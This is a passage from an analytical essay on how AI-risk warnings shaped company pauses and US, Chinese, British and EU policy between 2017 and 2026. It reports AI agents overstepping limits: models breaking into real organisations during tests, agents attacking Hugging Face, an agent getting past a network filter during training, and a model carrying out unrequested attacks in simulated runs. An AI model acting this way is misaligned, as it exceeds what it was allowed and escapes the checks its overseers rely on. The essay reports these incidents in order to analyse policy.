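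Outsiders can check parts of the warning itself, however. The partners can see whether the flaws in their own software are real, although several of them, including Google and Amazon, have also invested in Anthropic. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimated that an early version could complete about half of software tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, though METR considers its current tests unreliable beyond that length. In July, Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reported that Anthropic had found that three models, including the later Mythos 5, had broken into real organisations during badly configured tests. This evidence suggests that the danger was more than a sales pitch, but it does not show why Anthropic publicised it.

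Anthropic's revenue was growing fast before the announcement. According to Clubic's *It surprised us* (2026), Amodei said that revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80 times in the first quarter of the year, when the company had planned for 10 times. At that rate, revenue roughly triples in three months. By the end of July annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, according to a single source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion* (2026). At the first-quarter pace, revenue would have multiplied by about 4.3 between the end of March and the end of July, so growth sped up after the warning only if annualised revenue was below about $15 billion at the end of March.

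Sales of Mythos Preview can explain little of this revenue, because Anthropic offered the model only to selected organisations. Most of it must have come from products that customers could already buy, such as Claude Code. The warning might have helped to sell Claude Code, because a model that finds hidden flaws in widely used software must understand code extremely well. But customers who bought Claude Code after reading about Mythos may have cared only about the model's skill, not the danger it posed.

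### The pauses of 2026

Issuing a warning costs a company almost nothing, but stopping work delays the company and may lose it customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026. The table draws on OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and reports by Axios, the Press Trust of India and Reuters. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for what it does.

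| What the company did | Made public | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August | 18 August | Its agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July |
| Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks | 31 August | It disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations |
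| OpenAI paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | By 25 September | An agent got past a network filter during training on 20 September |
| OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests |

The Associated Press gave a different trigger for the September pause, namely that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites over the summer.

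Neither company seems to have published what this cost. Suppose GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised OpenAI's revenue, reportedly $70 billion a year, by 5 percent (an invented figure). Each month of delay would then cost about $290 million, or 1 percent of the $30 billion that OpenAI was trying to raise. Losing ground to competitors may cost more. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led OpenAI to stop, and Google announced a new flagship model on 30 September.

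Anthropic's halt had a cost of another kind, because evaluations are also how a company learns what its models can do.

Marketing is a poor explanation for most of these acts. A business that wants an AI agent to handle its accounts will not be reassured to hear that the next version exceeds its permissions, and the news about GPT-6.1 Astra came out through the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI might also have shelved the agent if it cared only about profit, because selling a defective one would expose it to complaints and lawsuits.

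The dates best fit the explanation that companies acted under pressure after incidents, since every act in the table followed a failure. By the time of the September pause, a senator had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. In February 2026, before any of these incidents, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

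A company's pause after an incident is weaker evidence of sincerity than a pause when nothing has gone wrong, because regulators and customers are watching and even a cynical company has reason to pause. Suppose, using invented figures, that an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or cynical. If a sincere company would pause after a public failure 90 percent of the time and a cynical one 60 percent, seeing the pause should raise her belief that the company is sincere from 50 to only 60 percent. If nothing had gone wrong, and a sincere company would pause 20 percent of the time and a cynical one 2 percent, a pause should raise it to about 91 percent.

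OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is harder to interpret. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber danger, the highest in its framework, and two days later it began releasing the model. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested an earlier version without OpenAI's cyber safeguards. That version carried out a complete attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an older OpenAI model. This independent test supports OpenAI's warning, but Merchant's 2023 objection that a company truly afraid of its product would not release it so widely still applies.

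## How the United States government came to treat AGI as a security matter

Investors who believe a warning about AI can buy or sell shares, but governments can also impose rules on companies. In dealing with companies that build AI or sell the chips for it, the United States banned exports, demanded test results and barred a firm from government contracts between 2022 and 2026.

Securitisation is political scientists' term for turning an issue into a security matter, which makes exceptional measures acceptable. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argue that this begins when a speaker presents something as an existential threat to what the audience values and claims that the threat justifies such measures. The issue becomes a security matter only if the audience agrees. Chip sales to China, for example, are ordinary trade policy until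 officials persuade Congress that the chips could decide a war.

In this theory, an existential threat can be a threat to one country rather than to all of humanity. Most of the famous AI warnings are about AGI endangering everyone, which is a reason to hold back every laboratory. Most official statements are instead about the danger to the United States if a rival has AGI, which is a reason for the country to build it first.

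American officials have heard three main arguments for taking an interest in AGI: people might lose control of it, whoever builds it first will gain decisive power, and, according to AI companies, regulation at home would hand the lead to China. Only the argument about control comes directly from the warnings, although some of the people who issued them have also made the argument about power.

### Before the famous warnings

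The American military was paying for AI decades before Bostrom's book. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, partly because Japan had announced a national plan for intelligent computers. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002) puts the cost at about $1 billion over ten years. The planned products included a self-driving land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. In 2017, after a revival in machine learning, the Pentagon started Project Maven to analyse drone video.

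People worried about AI risk reached the government more through appointments than through publicity. Jason Matheny worked at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed before becoming director of IARPA, the American intelligence services' research agency, in 2015. A 2017 study for Matheny by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan compared AI with nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology. It recommended preserving American leadership, supporting peaceful uses and reducing the risk of catastrophe, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). Matheny later founded CSET, a research centre at Georgetown, with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, and then held a senior White House post on technology and national security.

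He also sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who later invested in Anthropic, chaired it, and its fifteen members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. The commissioners began their final report, published in March 2021, by warning that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They wanted the armed forces ready to use AI by 2025, federal spending on non-military AI research of $32 billion a year by 2026, and a lead of at least two generations over China in chipmaking. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, but wanted only humans to be able to authorise a nuclear strike. They mainly feared that China would overtake the United States. They discussed unreliable AI mostly as a problem because soldiers and agencies would not trust their own systems.

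On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train AI and of the equipment to make them. Officials said that China could use the chips to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. The restrictions are probably the government's most consequential action on AI. They came almost eight weeks before ChatGPT and five months before the pause letter, so the warnings of 2023 can't have caused them. Matheny, who has roots in the AI-risk community, had left the White House a few months earlier and may have influenced the preparations, but the public justification was about China's military.

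### The hearing and Biden's order

At the Senate hearing of 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read back to Altman his 2015 warning that superhuman AI threatened humanity's existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs.

Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world. He proposed an agency to license the most capable models, and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for global rules. China came up only briefly. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether AI could let a drone choose its own target, Altman said people shouldn't allow it, but agreed it was possible.

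President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It covered fraud, discrimination, job losses and competition as well as national security, and it reflected the warnings about AI risk more clearly than any earlier official document. Its definition of a dangerous model included systems that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies report their safety tests for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, about five times the research group Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

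That December, Politico reported that RAND, a think tank that Matheny now ran and Open Philanthropy helped to fund, had worked on the drafting. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had also grown more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which an AI goes rogue.

### Situational Awareness

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed that spring, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that argued for state involvement more forcefully than any official had. He estimated that more computing power and better algorithms would increase the effective computation behind the best models about 100,000 times in the four years after GPT-4. He noted that a similar increase had separated GPT-2, which he compared to a preschooler, from GPT-4, which he compared to a clever high-school student. He argued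 that another such jump would make AGI "strikingly plausible" by 2027, and that automated AI researchers could then produce superintelligence within about a year.

Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would give the country that had it a decisive military advantage, and that AI labs were so badly guarded that China could steal their secrets. He expected the government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could handle such a weapon. His essay also has a chapter on the unsolved problem of controlling systems smarter than humans. He argued that a country could spend some months on safety if it led by two years, but not if it led by two months. On this reasoning, the fear of losing control becomes another reason to stay far ahead.

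This part of his argument holds only if whoever is ahead uses the lead to be more careful. Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports his argument, but in that model the danger is greatest when two teams are closely matched, and an American sprint could create that situation by provoking China to sprint too.

The essay attracted money as well as readers. Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm focused on AGI, with early backing from investors including Daniel Gross, later a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that the firm managed more than $1.5 billion. Aschenbrenner is the clearest example of one person issuing a warning and making an investment pitch. Ivanka Trump recommended the essay on social media in September 2024, six weeks before her father won the election. Her post shows that the essay reached people close to the next president,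 but not that it changed a policy.

### A memorandum and a Manhattan Project

In a national security memorandum of 24 October 2024, Biden turned several of these concerns into official instructions. He directed the government's AI Safety Institute to test, within 180 days, whether at least two frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, or carry out malicious acts autonomously. He also told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, and the intelligence agencies to watch for foreign operations against AI companies. Officials were now treating these companies both as a possible source of danger and as national assets to protect.

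Four weeks later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on China, went much further. The first of the 32 recommendations in its 2024 report was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, which it defined as AI at least as good as people at every cognitive task. The commission also recommended long-term contracts for AI and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies they needed. The recommendation did not address the risk of losing control of AI.

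Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had offered hardly any evidence that China was racing to AGI. If the commission was wrong, its mistake would resemble one that partly led to the original Manhattan Project, the overestimate of German progress that Einstein later regretted.

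Some people who feared AGI opposed the idea. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a bid for dominance would invite rivals to sabotage it. Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety had organised the extinction statement, Schmidt had chaired the 2021 commission, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They proposed a form of deterrence in which each power can disable the other's most threatening AI projects. According to Hatz, their strategy also calls for keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors and using AI to make the United States more competitive.

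### Trump's first year and the companies' case

The argument about leadership had already spread to both parties. On 14 January 2025, Biden ordered support for large data centres and the power stations to run them. In *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order* (2025), issued the same day, Kamala Harris recalled her speech in London during the global AI safety summit and wrote that realising the speech's vision of AI in the public interest required the country to "remain the global leader on AI". She also cited competitive advantage and national security.

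Six days later Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) called the order dangerous, saying that it burdened companies and threatened American technological leadership.

The AI companies had encouraged this view. In March 2025 the administration asked for advice on an AI plan, and OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" (Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). The security argument also supported something OpenAI wanted anyway, which was to keep the right to train models on copyrighted work. Without that right, it argued, "the race for AI is effectively over". Altman had asked the Senate for licensing in 2023, but at a Senate hearing in May 2025 he said that requiring government approval for new models would be "disastrous".

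In its submission that March, Anthropic said it expected extremely capable AI by late 2026 or early 2027. It asked the government to test models for threats to national security and to make 50 gigawatts of extra power available for AI by 2027. A reader could take the same forecast as a reason for caution or for building more infrastructure.

Trump's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, came out on 23 July 2025. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*, its message was that winning is both a national security and an economic imperative. Trump wrote in it that breakthroughs could "reshape the global balance of power". The plan called for fewer regulations, more data centres and faster military adoption. It also included research on controlling AI systems and tests of frontier models for cyber and biological dangers. On the same day Trump signed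 an order to promote AI exports. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) cites economic growth, national security and global competitiveness together.

In November 2025 Trump invoked the Manhattan Project for his Genesis Mission, a state-led effort to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The commission, by contrast, had wanted a state programme to build AGI. According to a Reuters report carried by TRT World, Trump's order places the country in a decisive technological race.

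### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Until 2026 the laboratories and the military mostly agreed. Anthropic said in June 2024 that it was the first AI company to put frontier models on classified government networks, and in July 2025 it was one of four companies to sign military contracts worth up to $200 million each. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, traces how the relationship broke down. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic asked to exclude fully autonomous weapons, for which it considered current models too unreliable, and mass surveillance of Americans, which it thought violated fundamental rights.

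On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply chain risk. The government normally reserves this label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The formal decision followed on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both.

In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one of the designations, finding it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The rulings differed mainly because the laws are worded differently. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals judges accepted that Anthropic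 had shown no hostile intent but held that the statute before them didn't require any.

The evidence before the appeals court concerned whether Claude and Anthropic would do what the government asked. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would violate its terms of use. Officials feared that soldiers might die if the model refused to cooperate in battle. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after installing it. The judges still found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

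The Pentagon feared that an AI system would refuse orders because it was following its maker's rules, while AI safety researchers worry about systems that refuse orders because they are pursuing their own aims. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave his reasons on television on 20 November, complaining that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two exceptions the company says it requested.

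Marcus blames warnings for part of this quarrel, but the public record contains little to support him. The closest evidence is a November 2026 court brief that cites Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose (Foretek 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Lawyers for a group allied with Trump used those statements to defend a decision that officials had made eight months earlier. The brief can't have caused that decision, but it shows how easily a company's warnings can be used as evidence against it.

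Security officials also disagreed with each other. Seventeen former officials, including Sullivan and the former intelligence director Avril Haines, asked the appeals court to reconsider. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that Hegseth had decided first and found reasons afterwards, and that the ruling could deprive the government of access to advanced AI while it competes with China. In November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) judged that the full court would probably rehear the case.

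The dispute doesn't seem to have frightened customers or investors. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store the day after Trump's order. Harris and Cho put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $14 billion in mid-February and more than $47 billion in May. Anthropic claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, but it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, the most of any company so far, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Publicity from the dispute may have helped, and so may the new models Anthropic released during those months.

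### Mythos and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding software flaws for general release. The announcement had a more visible effect on the government than the argument over weapons. In May Michael called the model "a separate national security moment". On 2 June Trump signed an order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He began by praising the industry and his own removal of regulations, then wrote that advanced AI also introduces "new national security considerations". The order set up a voluntary scheme for the government to assess frontier models. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the cyber defence agency CISA were to develop a secret test to decide which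 models the scheme covers.

Ten days later the Commerce Department required Anthropic to keep its new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from every foreign national, even those inside the United States. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, apparently because it couldn't separate users by nationality. Officials lifted the restriction on 30 June.

Anthropic warned that Mythos was dangerous, a senior official repeated the point, and within three months the government had set up a testing scheme and briefly restricted the model's successors. This sequence suggests that the warning influenced the government. But officials could also examine the model's capability directly, and they might have reacted the same way if Anthropic had released Mythos without comment and hackers had shown what it could do. In either case, the government's attention kept two products off the market for eighteen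 days.

### The accord and the new word

On 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* lists four layers of oversight: controls inside each company, a team to check them, outside auditors and a committee of the board. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical threats. Companies also commit to monitoring their models' "alignment" and making sure that models don't hack systems "in unintended ways", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

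These passages reflect the same concerns as the warnings, although the recent break-ins probably did more than any book or letter to get them included. The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Bostrom's book had made the word famous as a name for a possible catastrophe, and it now became the government's official term for the technology. The order's full text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, attributes the change to the technology's promise and "limitless opportunities" and doesn't mention danger. Trump had complained that "artificial"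 made it sound fake. The newspaper thought he wanted to improve AI's reputation, and cited a poll in which 71 percent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails.

The new term, "super intelligence", covers whatever the law already calls artificial intelligence. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401* defines that as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, a definition that includes spam filters. For now, a federal document about superintelligence may therefore concern AI that doesn't outperform people at anything. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new definition.

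Five days after the accord, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Michael as a vice chair and Hegseth as a member. Clayton has said that the country must stay ahead of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the Force's first studies include "model control and accountability", according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

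### What the documents cite

The table compares the reasons in each text. *Situational Awareness* is the only one that isn't official.

| Document | Catastrophe or lost control | China or other rivals | Commerce | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security commission report, March 2021 | Minor | Central | Yes | Central |
| Chip controls, October 2022 | Only as weapons China might build | Central | No | Central |
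| Senate hearing, May 2023 | Yes | Briefly | Yes | Briefly |
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Yes | Indirectly | Yes | Minor |
| *Situational Awareness*, June 2024 | Central | Central | Yes | Central |
| Security memorandum, October 2024 | Yes | Yes | Minor | Central |
| Manhattan Project proposal, November 2024 | No | Central | Contracts for companies | Yes |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Minor | Central | Central | Yes |
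| White House accord, September 2026 | Yes | No | Customers' trust | No |
| "Super Intelligence" order, September 2026 | No | No | Yes | No |

Concerns about China and military use appear from the start, while the risk of losing control of AI gets serious attention only from 2023. If the warnings had created the government's interest, loss of control should have come first. The warnings more probably added safety tests and reporting requirements to an interest that already existed.

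The Manhattan Project proposal fits the awareness hypothesis best. The commissioners adopted the idea of AGI, which had spread largely through AI laboratories and the people who feared them, but left out the danger. However, they may have learned of AGI from OpenAI's publicity as easily as from any warning, and the recommendation doesn't name a source for the idea.

### Did the state drive development?

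Landau-Taylor predicted that a government convinced of AI's importance would drive its development for military purposes. The Pentagon's demands in 2026 fit the military part of this prediction. Al Jazeera, as relayed by Adevărul, reported that the armed forces had already used Claude in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. They also used it in the war with Iran, even after the talks with Anthropic had collapsed, according to CNBC's reporting in Freedom Bunker. By May 2026, xAI, Google and six other companies had agreed to supply AI for classified systems.

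The state has done much less to drive development. Customers and private investors paid for frontier AI, and the government bought some of the results. Anthropic's military contract was worth at most $200 million, about 0.4 percent of its annualised revenue in May 2026. Even if all four military contracts of 2025 paid out in full, they would total $800 million, a fiftieth of the funding round OpenAI announced in March 2025.

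Public contracts leave out classified spending and other government help. Both Biden and Trump helped companies build data centres faster, and chip controls may have protected American laboratories from Chinese competitors. But the government also barred one leading company from military work and forced two of that company's models offline. So far Landau-Taylor has been right about what the military would want, but mostly wrong about who would pay for AI and set its pace.

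### Security and safety rules

Abiri, a law professor, argues that talk of an AI race has weakened oversight. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. His evidence includes Vice President JD Vance's warning in Paris in 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed that May. The ban's supporters said the United States would otherwise lose to China. That argument doesn't always succeed, as the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

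Abiri's main reply to those who favor racing is that a lead doesn't last. By his account, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so giving up safety rules gains very little time. Aschenbrenner would answer that a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI begins to improve itself. They disagree about whether AI will begin to improve itself, which can't be determined from last year's test scores.

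Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, partly blame the people who warn about AI risk. They argue that AI laboratories and safety organisations have used claims about an arms race and "speculative" existential risks to push AI into military use under lower standards than other dangerous equipment must meet. They contrast this with nuclear power, where elected representatives and regulators helped decide how much risk was acceptable, and the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. No public process has set such a limit for AI, so by default the companies choose their own.

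The Anthropic dispute partly contradicts them. Anthropic, a laboratory known for warning of catastrophe, refused to supply its models for autonomous weapons because the models were unreliable, which is close to their own objection. But it had already provided Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning, where errors can also kill people.

Security arguments have also produced safety measures. Biden's reporting requirement rested on a defence law. His administration's safety institute survived under Trump with "safety" removed from its name, and kept testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Work on discrimination and misinformation, which is harder to present as defence, lost its support. Hatz notes a precedent in the years after 1944, when the shock of the atomic bomb led governments to discuss proposals, such as the Baruch Plan, that would normally have seemed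 naive.

Safety measures that depend on security reduce openness. The NSA's test for frontier models is secret, and the government kept the whole review framework confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework. Outsiders can't tell whether a confidential test is strict, or whether officials use it mainly to get early access to useful models.

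The designation of Anthropic may also discourage other companies from setting limits. The former officials wrote in their brief that no company can keep a safety promise if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" brings a designation. Clayton, however, wants companies to report harmful incidents, and told an interviewer that people want to know "the government is the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). His task force has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to advise Trump on standards for advanced models and on the dangers of overregulation.

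## Responses in Britain, China and other governments

American officials were already worried about China when they heard the warnings about AI, so the American record alone can't show whether the warnings or the worry about China made them compete. Comparing countries helps a little, because if warnings make governments race, the governments that heard the most warnings should have raced hardest.

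Britain probably heard more warnings about AI risk than any other country of its size. Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* at Oxford, Hawking gave his best-known warning to the BBC, and Hinton was born in London, where DeepMind has its headquarters. Yet in AI, the British government became best known for a safety summit and an institute that tests models. The United Arab Emirates had no comparable group of scientists worried about AI, but it appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and agreed in May 2025 to host a planned five-gigawatt data-centre campus.

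These two cases are weak evidence against a simple version of the awareness hypothesis. Nobody has measured how many warnings each government heard, and the countries differ in other ways that matter more. The Emirates have money and cheap energy, while Britain couldn't have outspent the American companies even if its government had wanted to. China is a better test because it is the only country besides the United States with a realistic chance of leading.

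### China

In July 2017 China's State Council published a national AI plan. Its goals were to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth over 1 trillion yuan (then about $150 billion).

The usual explanation for China's July 2017 AI plan is AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in March 2016. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), the investor Kai-Fu Lee puts the match's Chinese audience at more than 280 million. Two professors who had advised the government told the *New York Times* in 2017 that the match had a profound effect on Chinese politicians. AlphaGo also beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, but officials must have written most of the plan by then, since it came out only two months later.

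Bostrom's book was available in Chinese from 2015, but the plan shows little sign of its influence. The State Council wanted AI to be safe and controllable, and it mentioned threats to jobs, privacy and the law, but human extinction was not among its concerns. The professors' testimony is second-hand, but it comes from people close to the drafting, and the influence it describes is a demonstration rather than a warning.

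China's response to ChatGPT is harder to explain by one event. In early March 2023, before GPT-4 and the pause letter, the Peking University AI researcher Zhu Songchun proposed to a national advisory body that China give AGI the same priority it once gave its nuclear weapons and first satellite. On 28 April, a month after the letter, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, called for attention to both developing AGI and preventing its risks. The Chinese phrase for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", so the leaders may not have had human-level machines in mind.

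The Chinese rules that followed mostly restricted what chatbots could tell people. From August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public had to follow the Communist Party's content rules, and those whose services could sway public opinion had to pass a security assessment. The rules did not cover research that companies kept to themselves.

Some Chinese scientists have warned about losing control of AI. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the search company Baidu, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the extinction statement. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists agreed that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In September 2024, a government standards committee published a safety framework that listed the risk that AI might gather resources, replicate itself and compete with people for control.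 At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI safety to a car's brakes, saying that a driver can't accelerate with confidence unless they work.

Ding's comparison treats safety as a way to go faster, and China has kept building AI. But its government has put much of its effort into using AI rather than reaching AGI first. A national policy from August 2025 aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek says its goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that his company was aiming for superintelligence.

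### Britain

On 24 April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce to build the country's own capability in foundation models, the large systems behind chatbots. A month later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the official account mentioned existential threats. In June he announced a global summit on AI safety and put Ian Hogarth in charge of the taskforce. Hogarth, who invested in AI start-ups, had warned in the *Financial Times* in April against a race to "God-like AI". Under him the taskforce shifted its focus to testing other developers' models for dangers.

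Britain is one of the few cases in which a warning seems to have moved money away from building AI. Officials had planned to fund AI capability, but within months they were funding safety research. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak also repeated the extinction statement's comparison of AI risk with pandemics and nuclear war in a speech on 26 October.

In June 2023, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, told a technology conference that he wanted Britain to be the home of both AI safety regulation and the AI industry. In a speech that October, however, he said that Britain would not rush to regulate. At the Bletchley Park summit on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The government turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute and tripled its planned spending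 on computers for AI research to £300 million.

Investment became a larger part of British AI policy after Labour won the July 2024 election. Matt Clifford, the technology investor who had helped organise the Bletchley summit as Sunak's representative, wrote the new government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. The plan, published in January 2025, recommended increasing public computing power for AI twentyfold by 2030. A month later ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day they announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring AI into public services. The institute continued to study how people might lose control of AI, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research with several partners.

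Britain's response therefore combined restraint with promotion, but the restraint was voluntary, since the institute relies mainly on companies agreeing to have their models tested. The promotion was small by the industry's standards. Even £300 million was less than a twentieth of what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI that January.

### The European Union

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 with no specific rules for general-purpose models. After months of negotiation, member states added some in the version they adopted in December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out. The warnings of 2023 can't have prompted those rules, but they seem to have influenced what came next.

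On 17 April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament, including the two leading work on the AI Act, published a reply to the pause letter. They found parts of it alarmist but shared some of its concerns. They promised rules designed for very powerful AI and asked for a global summit. In September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the extinction statement in her annual address to the parliament. In the same speech, she offered European start-ups the use of public supercomputers to train their models.

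Concerns about competition almost stopped the EU's AI rules in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed that companies regulate themselves through codes of conduct, partly to protect young firms such as Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Industry also lobbied more than other groups. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, cites a count by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory of 97 senior Commission meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

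The final text, agreed that December, kept binding duties. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The preamble mentions models that escape human control or copy themselves, dangers that had featured much more in the warnings than in the Commission's original proposal.

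These rules count as a restraining effect of the warnings, but they don't limit how large a model can be or how soon a company can build the next one. Testing takes time and staff, though it adds little work for laboratories that already test their models. Nobody has shown that the act delayed a frontier model by a specific number of months.

### How often politicians mention the subject

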